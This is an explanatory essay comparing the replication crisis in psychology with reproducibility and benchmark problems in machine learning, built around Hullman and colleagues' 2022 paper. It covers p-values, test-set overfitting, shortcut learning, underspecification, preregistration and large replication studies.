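# "The Worst of Both Worlds": shared errors of inference in machine learning and psychology

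## The 2022 paper and the two ways of learning from data

Since about 2011, psychologists have found that many of their field's published findings do not hold up when someone else repeats the experiment. More recently, researchers in machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn tasks from examples, have reported that outsiders cannot reproduce some results and that some programs score well in the laboratory but badly elsewhere. *The Worst of Both Worlds* (Hullman, Kapoor and colleagues, 2022) examines whether machine learning has the same problem as psychology or one that only looks similar, and concludes that the two overlap a good deal. Researchers in both fields imply that a result holds far beyond the people or dataset they studied, and they leave so much about the study unspecified that critics have trouble proving them wrong.

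### Where the question came from

The comparison grew out of a narrower question about what machine learning papers claim. Jessica Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, began to wonder about this in 2021 while reading about bias in AI systems, and she explored it that August in a blog post, *What is a claim in ML-oriented research*. She wrote that psychologists often use explanatory modelling, in which they fit a mathematical function to a small amount of data because they want to interpret its parameters, the numbers inside it, as facts about people. Machine learning researchers use predictive modelling, fitting a function to a large amount of data because they want to claim that it will perform well on new cases.

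Even a claim about performance can be read narrowly or broadly. A reader of the post imagined a Go-playing program that trains successfully from only one random seed, the number that starts off a computer's random choices. Another reader replied that the claim to have built a program that beats top players would still hold, since anyone could check it in new matches, but the claim that the training method works would not. Hullman saw the same ambiguity in published comparisons. "We found a model that beats the older method on this dataset" is a much smaller claim than "models of this type beat the older method on this type of task", and readers of a paper with evidence for the smaller claim can easily come away believing the larger one.

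The post's main example was a group of civil-war prediction studies in which Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, had found errors. Both later co-wrote the 2022 paper, as did Priyanka Nanayakkara of Northwestern and Andrew Gelman, the Columbia statistician on whose blog Hullman was writing.

Others had compared the two fields before *The Worst of Both Worlds*. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, recommended several of psychology's reforms to machine learning because human minds and deep neural networks are both complex systems with surprising behaviour. They also noted that the analogy is limited because machine learning, even at its most scientific, remains an applied discipline. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, had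 a more specific doubt. In one attempt to reproduce the results of 255 machine learning papers, 85% of results were reproduced when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not respond. Large replication projects in other disciplines had found no comparable gain from the original authors' help. Machine learning might therefore have a problem with how results are reported, where psychology has a problem with the findings themselves, although Pineau and colleagues concede that authors who trusted their results may simply have been more willing to help.

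### One process, two examples

Hullman and colleagues treat a study in either field as a single process. Researchers set a goal, collect and prepare data, choose a kind of model, select and evaluate the version that fits best, and communicate a claim. An "error in learning" is anything that goes wrong in this process, including a badly chosen sample, a faulty calculation, or an inflated abstract.

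"The Worst of Both Worlds" includes, among its examples of psychological claims, the claim that thinking about old age makes people act old. It goes back to a 1996 article by Bargh, Chen and Burrows, who wanted to test whether a stereotype can influence behaviour without the person noticing. They predicted that people would walk more slowly, but not by how much. They had students unscramble sentences, which for one randomly chosen group contained words related to old age. An assistant with a hidden stopwatch then timed each student walking 9.75 metres along a corridor. There were 30 participants, according to Schupp, Giannouli and Surendran in *Florida Priming Effect*. The average times were 8.28 seconds after the old-age words and 7.30 seconds after neutral ones, as reproduced on the course page *Priming effect*.

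The model behind such a comparison fits on one line:

time = a + b × group + noise

Here "group" is 1 for students who saw old-age words and 0 for the others. To select the best version, the researcher finds the a and b that minimize the squared errors. With two groups, a is the neutral group's average (7.30) and b is the gap between the two averages (0.98). To evaluate b, the researcher divides it by its standard error, which is roughly how much b would vary from one sample of students to the next. The published ratio of 2.86 implies a standard error of about a third of a second. The p-value was below 0.01, and the publicized claim was about people in general.

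The American Statistical Association informally defines a p-value as the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if a specified model were true (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016, *The ASA's Statement on p-Values*). That model usually includes a null hypothesis that there is no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when p is 0.05 or less. If the words made no difference to walking speed, and the test's other assumptions held, fewer than one such experiment in a hundred would produce a gap this large. This does not mean that priming is 99% likely to be real, or that the effect is large. Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues (2026), in *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals*, reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found such misreadings in every group, from students to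 instructors in statistical methods.

In an invented but typical case from machine learning, a team wants a better image classifier, a program that names the main object in a photograph. The team uses a dataset, shared with many other teams, of 60,000 photographs, each labelled with the correct one of ten categories. Its model is a neural network, a function with millions of adjustable numbers. During training, the computer changes those numbers little by little to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the network's answers are from the right ones. This is supervised learning, because the examples come with known answers. The team trains the network on 50,000 photographs and keeps back 10,000 to test it. The network classifies 9,300 of the test photographs correctly. The best earlier model managed 9,250, so the team announces a new state of the art.

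The shared photographs, the task and the scoring rule together form a benchmark. Keeping some photographs out of training is a train-test split, meant to expose overfitting, in which a model learns accidents of its training examples that do not recur. A large enough network could memorise all 50,000 training photographs, score 100% on them and do little better than guess on the rest. The split guards against this, but the resulting score is less precise than it looks. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera (2026), in *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*, point out that a score can depend heavily on how the data are split, particularly in small datasets. They therefore use cross-validation, dividing the data into ten parts and testing on each in turn after training on the other nine. They repeat this ten times and look at the spread of scores. They also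 cite an audit of ten widely used benchmark test sets, which found that at least 3.3% of the labels, on average, were wrong. With that many errors, a model can only get a very high score by matching some of the wrong labels.

The deepest difference between the two examples concerns the data generating process, the real mechanism that produced the observations. In the corridor, it included each student's fitness, mood and hurry, the experimenter's manner and perhaps the words. The psychologist needs the one-line model to approximate that mechanism well enough for b to mean what it seems to mean. Random assignment helps because it evens out fitness and mood between the groups on average, but it cannot even out the manner of an experimenter who knows which student is in which group. Traditionally, the classifier's function need not resemble the mechanism behind its data, provided that its predictions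 are good. Hullman and colleagues think that machine learning researchers have relied too much on this freedom, and that the field's recent failures have led them back to questions about mechanism.

### Three ways to repeat a result

Complaints about "reproducibility" mix up several checks. The Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that runs large replication projects, separates them in *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* (2025). Testing reproducibility means repeating the same analysis on the same data, testing robustness means trying other justifiable analyses on the same data, and testing replicability means asking the same question with independent data. For the image classifier, a colleague could rerun the team's code on the same photographs, retrain the network with different but equally sensible settings, or collect new photographs and test the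 network on them.

Usage varies enough to mislead anyone who reads across fields, and the 2022 paper's own wording differs from the Center's.

| Check | Center for Open Science and Pineau and colleagues | Timoneda and Vallejo Vera | Hullman and colleagues, on machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, same analysis | reproducibility | replicability | reproducibility |
| Same data, different analysis or implementation | robustness | robustness | replication |
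| New data or new conditions | replicability | reproducibility | generalizability or robustness |

The walking experiment failed a test of replicability, on the Center's definitions, which match the most common usage. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) used infrared sensors to time 120 students over the same distance. The students averaged 6.27 seconds after old-age words and 6.39 after neutral ones, which was not a significant difference. A second experiment used 50 new students and ten experimenters, all of whom could see who was in which group. Five were led to expect the primed students to walk slowly, and the other five to expect them to walk fast. The sensors recorded slower walking after old-age words (6.95 seconds against 6.52) only where the experimenter expected it. Ten experimenters are too few to settle the matter, but the result makes it plausible that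 the original b measured, at least in part, a cause that the model left out. *Automaticity of social behavior*, an entry in FORRT's catalogue of replications, lists one other attempt, which also failed.

In her post, Hullman reasoned that a result nobody can reproduce from its own data is unlikely to replicate on new data. A commenter who works between psychology and linguistics objected that he can almost never reproduce published statistics, and that these failures have given him no information about whether the findings replicate. Hullman replied that she had in mind claims that one model outperforms another. If correcting an error reverses the ranking on the original data, the original claim has no support left to replicate. She seems right about that kind of claim, and the commenter seems right about the many papers whose numbers are off for more mundane reasons.

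The walking study is a small part of what psychologists call the replication crisis. According to Northwestern IPR's *'An Existential Crisis' for Science*, one marker of the crisis was a 2011 article in a leading journal in which the psychologist Daryl Bem presented evidence for extrasensory perception, using methods that looked sound. Accepted methods that could support that claim could support almost anything. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) describes a large collaboration, published in 2015, that tried to repeat a set of psychology experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had reported significant results, compared with 36% of the replications, which found effects about half the original size. Outright fraud explains little of this. In a survey of more than 2,000 psychologists that Bell and Kampman cite, 67% admitted to reporting results selectively, and 54% to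 presenting a hypothesis they had formed after seeing the results as if it had come first. The most recent large project, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), found that 55% of claims replicated.

### The worst of both worlds

Many researchers, including Hullman and colleagues, want to combine explanation with prediction, an approach known as integrative modelling. Yarkoni and Westfall (2017), for instance, argued that psychology would often make more progress if it prioritised prediction over explanation. Hullman and colleagues think psychologists could use prediction to avoid overfitting to noisy experiments, and machine learning researchers could use explanatory methods to find out what a model has learned. The paper's title refers to their worry that people will borrow a method without regard for its limits and assume that their work has become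 more rigorous because "now we do statistical testing" or "now we use a test/train split".

The two examples show how this could happen. Suppose a psychologist fits the walking model to 20 of the 30 students and tests it on the other ten. If the experimenter's expectations slowed one group, they also slowed the held-out members of that group, so the model will still predict their results well. The split would catch overfitting but not the experimenter's influence. Suppose the classifier team adds a p-value to its comparison of 93% with 92.5%. The p-value would apply only to photographs from the same source as the benchmark, and with a large enough test set even a trivial gap would be statistically significant.

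The borrowing has continued since 2022. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* takes up one of psychology's best-known reforms, in which researchers publicly commit to their hypotheses and analysis before running an experiment. Preregistration is obviously useful when a researcher can choose among many models, prompts and rules for excluding data. But Hullman and colleagues had already pointed out that it won't make a study replicate if the measurements are mostly noise.

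### How the authors made the comparison

The paper reviews formal and informal arguments from hundreds of other papers and reports no new experiment. Its authors found those papers by searching online, tracing citations and taking part in debates about replication over several years. They drew their examples mainly from experimental social psychology and from supervised classification, including deep neural networks, because both fields rely on data about human behaviour and make controlled comparisons. Programs that hold conversations or carry out long tasks on their own are outside that scope.

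A synthesis like this can show that an error occurs in both fields, since one well-documented case in each is enough, but not how often it occurs. The authors give no search terms and no rule for which papers to include, and much of what they collected is criticism by people who were looking for faults, so sound studies hardly appear. Lytsy and colleagues, by contrast, searched four databases, had two people independently screen each of 6,300 references, and listed the studies they rejected after a full reading. Even they could not pool their 55 studies into a single error rate, because the questions and the groups of people differed too much. Measuring how common an error is requires choosing a set of papers in advance and checking every one.

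## The errors the two fields share, and where they differ

Hullman and colleagues group the errors by stage of research, from preparing the data to communicating the claim, and the two fields share at least one error at every stage. The shared errors differ in detail because psychologists usually work with small, noisy samples, while machine learning researchers tune large, opaque models.

### Choosing the data and the model

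A psychologist studying political attitudes may have several ways to measure them and several reasonable rules for excluding participants. If she chooses among them after seeing which give a significant result, she will tend to find what she hoped for, possibly without realising she has done anything wrong. Researchers call this the garden of forking paths.

Machine learning researchers could also frame a prediction task in more than one way and publish only the most impressive result. *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier attempt to predict how often people would re-post a message on social media. When the researchers predicted whether a message would get at least ten re-posts, their accuracy was close to 100%. Few messages reach ten re-posts, so always answering "no" would also be right nearly every time. When they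 used the same data and model to predict the number of re-posts, they explained only about 35% of the variation.

Psychologists worry mainly about random measurement error, which can hide a small effect. Critics of machine learning worry more about systematic error, such as a measure that is less accurate for one social group, because someone may use the resulting program to make decisions about the people it measures badly.

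Researchers in both fields rely on large-sample guarantees that may not fit their case when they choose a model or design. Psychologists often put each participant in only one condition, so they don't have to work out how one condition affects the next. The difference between the group averages approaches the average effect as the random sample grows, but it can be badly wrong when the sample is small and people vary a lot. Machine learning theorists can prove limits on how much worse a model will do on new cases than the best available model. These proofs generally assume that the new cases come from the same source as the training examples, which stops being true when people change their behaviour or a hospital buys a different scanner.

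Psychologists also tend to overestimate the effects of single causes. The psychologist Paul Meehl used the term "crud factor" for the tendency of everything in human behaviour to correlate a little with everything else. Yet researchers have reported that recent shark attacks and the menstrual cycle have large effects on voting. If many such trivial influences had large effects on the same behaviour, they would interfere with one another, and none of the effects would look stable. Hullman and colleagues think machine learning researchers handle this better because they combine many weak predictors and don't need any one of them to be a cause.

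### Searching for significance and searching for a top score

Journals and conferences reward a p-value below 0.05 or a score above the previous best, so researchers search for such results. Two hypothetical studies show how this search inflates the published numbers.

In the psychology study, 25 people read a message and 25 others do not. The message truly raises some outcome by 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small effect. The standard error of the difference between the groups is:

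√(1/25 + 1/25) ≈ 0.28 standard deviations

The noise is therefore larger than the effect. To be significant, an estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, so above 0.55 or below −0.55. For an effect of this size, the chance of a significant result, called the study's statistical power, is about 11%. Any significant positive estimate is more than 2.7 times the true effect, and about one significant result in thirty has the wrong sign. Raising the power to 80% would take roughly 390 people per group.

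For the same true effect at 10% power, *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* calculates that significant results exaggerate the effect by about 3.5 times on average. Publishing every result would lower that ratio to 1.4 rather than 1, because the calculation ignores the sign of each estimate and noisy estimates can be large in either direction. *Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* recommends calculating power and likely exaggeration from a plausible effect size, both when planning a study and when interpreting one.

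In the machine learning study, a team tests 20 versions of a program on 500 questions. Each version would get 80% right in the long run. The standard error of a score is:

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 1.8 percentage points

The highest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The top-scoring version's score will therefore be about 3.3 points too high, although that version is no better than the others. In practice the errors are not independent, since every version answers the same questions and tends to miss the same hard ones. If the errors correlate at 0.5, half the variance is common to all the versions and does not affect which one scores highest, so the expected excess falls to about 2.4 points.

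A larger test set helps, but perhaps not enough. The image classifier in the earlier example scored 93% on 10,000 photographs, against 92.5% for the previous best. If the team had tried 20 versions with independent errors, all truly 92.5% accurate, the best would have scored about 93% on average. The standard protection is to choose the winner on a separate validation set and score it once on the test set. This protection fails if the team goes back and adjusts the model after seeing the test score.

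In a comment on Jessica Hullman's 2021 post, someone who used to work in language processing recalled that over 10 to 20 years, paper after paper in the field reported small gains on the official train-test split that did not hold up under cross-validation. This is one person's memory, but it is consistent with the arithmetic.

Machine learning researchers may also find it harder to notice their own searching. Psychologists mostly adjust things they understand, such as the stimuli or the rule for excluding participants. Machine learning researchers adjust hyperparameters, the settings that govern training, such as how much the computer changes the network's numbers at each step. Often nobody can explain why one setting works better than another. Researchers also have a reason to tune their own model more thoroughly than the older model they hope to beat. Jessica Hullman and colleagues cite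 work in which newer methods lost their advantage once the older ones were tuned better. Hullman suggested that psychologists may have a similar interest in a control condition that performs badly.

### Shortcuts and underspecification

Psychologists often test a few dozen students and then report findings about "people". Machine learning researchers similarly report a score on a set of passages and questions as a measure of "reading comprehension". That label raises the problem of construct validity, which is whether a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure. For example, a program might answer many of the questions without using the passages.

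Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails under more demanding conditions. They trained a small network to tell stars from moons on images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement, but no better than guessing once the shapes moved, because it had learned position and not shape. They also cite a network that appeared to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It had largely learned to recognise the hospital, partly from a metal token visible in the scan, which helped because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others.

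Recent models that handle both text and images still have some of this problem. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o correctly answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions in MMMU, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images. A text-only model trained on MMMU's own questions learned little from them, so GPT-4o was probably using general knowledge rather than patterns peculiar to the test. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) reports that 14 models scored 9 to 23 percentage points above chance on another test when given only the text, compared with roughly 45 to 55 points above chance when given the full input. Text shortcuts therefore accounted for a minority of those models' performance.

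Underspecification is a related problem. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data. They trained the same image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. Average accuracy on the usual test was 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7% and the standard deviation was 2.4 points. Even on the usual test, two of the models disagreed on 16% of the images on average.

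A shortcut can exist without underspecification. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. On such data, a model that used the ink would score higher than one that ignored it, so every well-trained copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, the copies have different faults, and a good one may be among them, but researchers cannot identify it from the test score. The star-and-moon task combines both problems, because shape would have predicted the answers as well as position did.

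Someone therefore has to decide which features should matter, such as lung tissue rather than a hospital's token. That requires a belief about how the images came to have their labels (the data generating process). Hullman and colleagues conclude that prediction and explanation are less distinct in this respect than earlier comparisons implied. Their argument is persuasive when people use a model beyond its original data, but a model used only on patients from the same hospitals, in the same proportions, might lose little accuracy by relying on the token.

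### Claims that are hard to refute

The most ambitious argument in *The Worst of Both Worlds* is that many claims in both fields are irrefutable, in the sense that new observations cannot count against them. In psychology, Hullman and colleagues blame hypotheses that predict only an effect's existence or direction. In the 1996 walking experiment, for instance, a delay of any size would have supported the hypothesis. To refute the hypothesis, a critic would have to show that the effect is zero, but no finite sample can rule out a very small one. Defenders can also attribute a failed replication to different participants or words, because the original claim did not specify which people and materials it covered.

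A typical machine learning paper reports that a new model reached a certain accuracy on a benchmark, such as a set of photographs. Testing the model on new photographs can't contradict that claim, which concerns only the photographs in the benchmark. It could test the broader claim that the model is better at recognising objects, but benchmark creators rarely describe the source of their data precisely enough for anyone to draw a second sample from it. A poor result might only mean that the new photographs are harder. Hullman and colleagues say that such a paper contributes a useful tool, which researchers then confuse with scientific knowledge.

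"Irrefutable" seems too strong. Rerunning the code can expose a false score, and a large enough experiment can show that an effect is too small to matter. Hullman and colleagues themselves cite researchers who collected new data for an existing benchmark, as others did for the image benchmark ImageNet, and found that the original claims no longer held. It would be safer to say that these claims take much less work to make than to refute, and that few people try to refute them.

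Machine learning researchers might answer that they don't take published claims at face value anyway. The former language-processing researcher who commented on Jessica Hullman's post had a friend in the field who saw no crisis, because nobody believed a result until several laboratories had reproduced it. The commenter said he would find this more reassuring if tenure and promotion committees cared as much about reproduction as about publication. The friend may well be right about how experts behave, but their private scepticism doesn't help an outsider who reads the paper, and somebody still has to reproduce the results. The commenter had spent months trying to reimplement a method from published pseudocode, a simplified outline of a program, that didn't match what the original researchers had run.

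Hullman and colleagues concede that machine learning may be better placed than psychology to correct itself. They describe a "cat and mouse" dynamic in which one group exposes a weakness and another changes the training procedure to remove it. For example, after researchers showed that tiny changes to an image could fool a classifier, others developed methods that made classifiers more robust. A psychologist whose effect fails to replicate has no comparable way to repair it. But machine learning researchers risk optimizing for each new test, and a method chosen because it does well on one set of unusual images may do no better on others.

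### What reform can repair

Open data and preregistration have become signs of careful work in psychology. Hullman and colleagues think the association may be real, since careful researchers are more likely to adopt such practices, but they warn that it may no longer hold once people treat the practices as proof of quality. Preregistering the invented study of 25 people per group would prevent a search through alternative analyses but would not reduce the noise, so the power would stay at 11% and significant estimates would be just as exaggerated. Such a study needs better measurements, more participants or a theory that predicts a larger effect.

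*Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity* (2024) goes further and argues that preregistration can give a lucky guess more credit than it deserves. On this account, preregistration helps when researchers treat the plan as fixed, which makes sense only if they already know that the test's assumptions hold. They know this in industrial quality control, but rarely when they study a new research question.

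Hofman, Hullman and colleagues nevertheless tried to adapt preregistration to predictive modelling. Their template has two parts. Before training, researchers state the question, the outcome, the input variables, how they will construct the test data and measure success, and which older models they will compare theirs with. After training but before testing, they record the final model and its settings, any departures from the first plan, and whether they have already used the test data.

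Six doctoral students tried the template in 90-minute sessions, predicting depression among teenagers from a survey with 12 possible outcome variables and 24 possible predictors. Several needed reminders to commit to a choice. During training, one came to prefer a different way of filling in missing values but kept to the registered method. When the researchers then asked what the students would do if the test score were disappointing, three described going back to the test data in ways that could have biased the result if they did not report it, even though they had just used a procedure designed to prevent this.

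Because the study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the template made scores more accurate, it is better evidence that the problem exists than that the template solves it. Hofman and colleagues also acknowledge that a researcher can preregister a poor measure of success or an unrepresentative dataset.

*External validation of machine learning models* (Gallitto, Englert and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary preregistration is poorly suited to predictive modelling, because researchers cannot know the best settings before they start training. It recommends publishing the finished model, with every parameter and data-processing step, and only then collecting new data to test it. Researchers can experiment freely while they build the model, but they cannot adjust it to the test data because those data have not been collected yet.

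*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) reports registered forecasts of how GPT-5.4 Thinking, an OpenAI model, would behave in real use. After the model's release, but before looking at the outcomes, the researchers improved their method and registered new forecasts. After seeing the outcomes, they found and corrected an error that had made a competing forecasting method look weaker than it was. Registration let readers see when the researchers made each change.

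Preregistration is harder to enforce when an experiment's subjects are AI models that anyone can query for pennies. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* reports a simulation of anchoring, the tendency for a number seen beforehand to pull later estimates towards it. Across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt and other choices, the measured effect ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could run every combination, pick one that gives the result they want, and only then preregister it.

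Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose that researchers register a plan and run it on the next suitable model released. They tested the idea on two tasks with no real effect to find: classifying peer reviews from 2020 as AI-written or not, and identifying which of two days' food diaries contained fewer calories. Among the setups that produced a false effect on one model, 73.9% in the review task and 72.7% in the diary task failed to produce it on the next. In their own preregistered test, six of seven such setups failed to reproduce the false effect.

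In the diary task, Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. Coin tosses would reach that level about 31% of the time, so around 69% of lucky results would disappear on the next attempt anyway. Only two results in the task reached 59%, the threshold they give for statistical significance. Their protocol filters out luck, as preregistration should, but the diary task provides little evidence of how well it would stop a manipulation strong enough to produce a significant result.

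## What happens when results are tested again

### Psychology and its neighbours

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded a programme called SCORE, in which 865 researchers checked claims from social science papers published between 2009 and 2018. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* reports that 55% of the claims retested in this programme replicated, meaning that the new study found a statistically significant effect in the same direction. That figure weights every claim equally, and some papers contributed several. When each paper counts once, 49% of 164 papers replicated, as did 49% of the 58 in psychology. For about 40% of the papers, the new study found no significant effect, and for almost 10% it found a significant effect in the opposite direction.

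The effects also shrank. In psychology, the median correlation fell from 0.29 in the original studies to 0.11 in the replications. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so for a typical finding that share fell from about 8% to about 1%.

The replications were large enough to detect effects of the size originally reported, and half had at least a 99.6% chance of doing so. They were less likely to detect the smaller effects that may really exist. Across all disciplines, the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and the median replication had a sample of 545. A study of that size would detect a correlation of 0.25 almost every time but would miss one of 0.10 about a third of the time. Some of the failed replications therefore probably tested real effects that the original studies had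 overestimated.

The replication rate also depends on how success is defined, and ranged from 28.6% to 74.8% across thirteen criteria. The highest rate comes from pooling the original and new results and testing whether the combined effect is significant, so the original result is partly used to confirm itself. The lowest comes from checking whether the original estimate falls inside the replication's confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the new data. A replication that finds a clear effect can still fail this test if the effect is much smaller or larger than the original. The significance criterion suits a claim that an effect exists, but the confidence interval criterion is more useful for judging how big the effect is.

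The researchers drew papers at random from well-known journals, but they could only replicate studies that somebody had the time, money and expertise to repeat. Psychology made up 25% of the eligible papers and 35% of the completed replications. Nobody knows whether the studies that were too demanding to repeat would have replicated more or less often.

*Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (Center for Open Science, 2026) reports that SCORE also tested reproducibility and robustness. Only 24% of 600 papers had data available. Researchers were able to test 143 papers, and repeating the original analysis gave the published result at least approximately for 74% of them and precisely for 54%. These figures were 91% and 77% when researchers had the original data and code, but 38% and 11% when they had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Poor reporting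 is evidently common in social science too, though Pineau and colleagues had suspected it was a particular problem of machine learning.

For the robustness test, at least five analysts independently reanalyzed the data from each of 100 papers, using whatever methods they thought best. Only 34% of the reanalyses came within 0.05 standard deviations of the original effect, but 74% led to the original conclusion. 24% showed no effect or were inconclusive, and 2% showed the opposite effect.

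A further SCORE analysis found that these measures of credibility are only weakly related to one another. This gives some support to the commenter on Jessica Hullman's post who saw no link between reproducibility and replicability. People were better guides to which findings would replicate. When the programme asked them for forecasts, they were right 76% to 78% of the time on the best-performing measures.

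### New photographs for old benchmarks

Machine learning researchers have an advantage when they retest a claim, because they can often run the same model again. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, did this with two benchmarks that researchers had competed on for almost a decade, CIFAR-10 (tiny pictures in ten categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). They took new images from the original sources, which for ImageNet meant photographs uploaded to Flickr at around the same time. They followed the original instructions for choosing and labelling images, and built new test sets of 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Then they ran published models on the new sets, without retraining where possible.

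Every model did worse. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network whose success in 2012 started the boom in deep learning, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. A straight line fits the ImageNet results well:

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A model that scored 80% on the old images would be expected to score 68.6% on the new ones. The slope was 1.11, so a model that scored one point higher than another on the old images tended to score 1.11 points higher on the new ones. On CIFAR-10, the slope was 1.69.

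Recht and colleagues split the difference between a model's old and new error rates into three parts:

old error − new error = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + generalization gap

The adaptivity gap comes from tuning models to the particular images in the old test. The distribution gap comes from any systematic difference between the old and new images, such as the new ones being harder. The generalization gap comes from chance in picking the new test images.

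Luck explains little of the drop, since a score on 10,000 images is accurate to within about one point. Later models, which had more rounds of tuning to the old test behind them, made larger gains on the new images than on the old ones. If tuning had caused the drop, those gains should have been smaller. Recht and colleagues therefore think that most of the drop comes from a distribution gap. They acknowledge that tuning might have inflated every model's old score by about the same amount, which their experiment could not detect.

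This is reassuring for anyone worried about the search for top scores, but ImageNet's size may be part of the reason. Most researchers tested their models on 50,000 images, and on a test that large, picking the luckiest of 20 equally good models would add only about 0.3 points. That is negligible when models differ by tens of points, but it can decide which model holds the record. The best model on the old images led the fourth by 0.4 points, but on the new images the fourth came first and the previous leader came third.

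Recht and colleagues showed each candidate photograph for the new ImageNet test to at least ten paid online workers and recorded how many picked it as an example of its category. To see how much the choice of images mattered, they then made three versions of the test, all using correctly labelled photographs from the same pool.

| How they chose the new images | Average share of workers who picked each image | Average change in accuracy |
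|---|---|---|
| The images that workers picked most often | 93% | +2.1 points |
| Images that at least 70% of workers picked | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Images matched to the original test | 73% | −11.8 points |

Workers picked the original images 71% of the time on average, so the matched version should have been about as easy as the old test. But the matching had a statistical flaw. If 73% of all workers would pick an image, the share among ten of them will typically be off by about 14 points. Flickr supplied many unclear photographs, and some got into the new test because an unusually high share of their ten workers happened to pick them. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) made this argument in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* and estimated that correcting for the flaw left only about 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. Selecting on a noisy measurement,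 which exaggerates effects in psychology, had here exaggerated the drop found in a replication.

Hullman and colleagues say the original claims no longer hold when researchers collect new data for a benchmark. For ImageNet, this is true of only some claims. The claim that a model recognises 83% of objects did not hold up on the matched images, but the claim that it is much better than AlexNet did, since the order of the models barely changed. A claim that a model is the new state of the art is doubtful when its lead is a few tenths of a point. Claims that a classifier had matched human accuracy also look weaker, because the model's score depends so much on which photographs it is tested on. In a small experiment with CIFAR-10, people did about as well on the new images that were hardest for models as on the hardest old ones.

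When psychology results were tested again, their order changed much more than that of the image classifiers. Across all of SCORE, the rank correlation between original and replicated effect sizes was 0.43. The comparison is a little unfair, because the classifiers spanned a decade of progress and their scores differed by far more than the noise.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, studies the success of benchmarks. In *The emerging science of benchmarks*, Hardt (2024) lists the external validity of model rankings (whether they hold up beyond the original test) among the topics where results challenge conventional wisdom. In his book, *the emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he points out that benchmarks worked even though machine learning researchers put test sets on the internet, against statisticians' advice to lock them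 in a vault.

Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of how rankings could survive when scores do not, though they don't insist that it is the true explanation. Suppose each classifier has a skill, s, and each image has a difficulty. The chance of a correct answer is Φ(s − difficulty), where Φ converts any number into a probability using the bell curve. If the difficulties in a test follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then:

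accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Harder images raise μ and lower every classifier's score, but more skilled classifiers still score higher. If σ stays the same, the increase in μ that lowers the best model's score from 82.9% to 72.2% would lower AlexNet's from 56.5% to about 42%, close to its actual score of 44%.

### From benchmark scores to office work

A single skill score is a reasonable approximation for classifiers that learned the same task from the same photographs. It works less well for language models, which different companies train on different data for many kinds of work. Their ranking can change because a new test measures different skills, even if the old test was accurate.

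Epoch AI, a research group that combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index, checked its rankings against its own office work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) describes a first test in October 2026 of six models on 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on the index, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, but *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that both averaged 65% on the office tasks.

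The opposite happened a month later, when Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra now led the index and were roughly tied on it, but when Epoch graded their work by hand, Astra averaged 65% and Fable was 17 points higher. None of the six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

The 17-point gap is a rough estimate. If the difference between two models had a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, its average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of about 7.5 points. The gap would then be hard to attribute to chance, but its true size could be much smaller or larger. The tasks and standards also come from one organisation, and another employer might rank the models differently.

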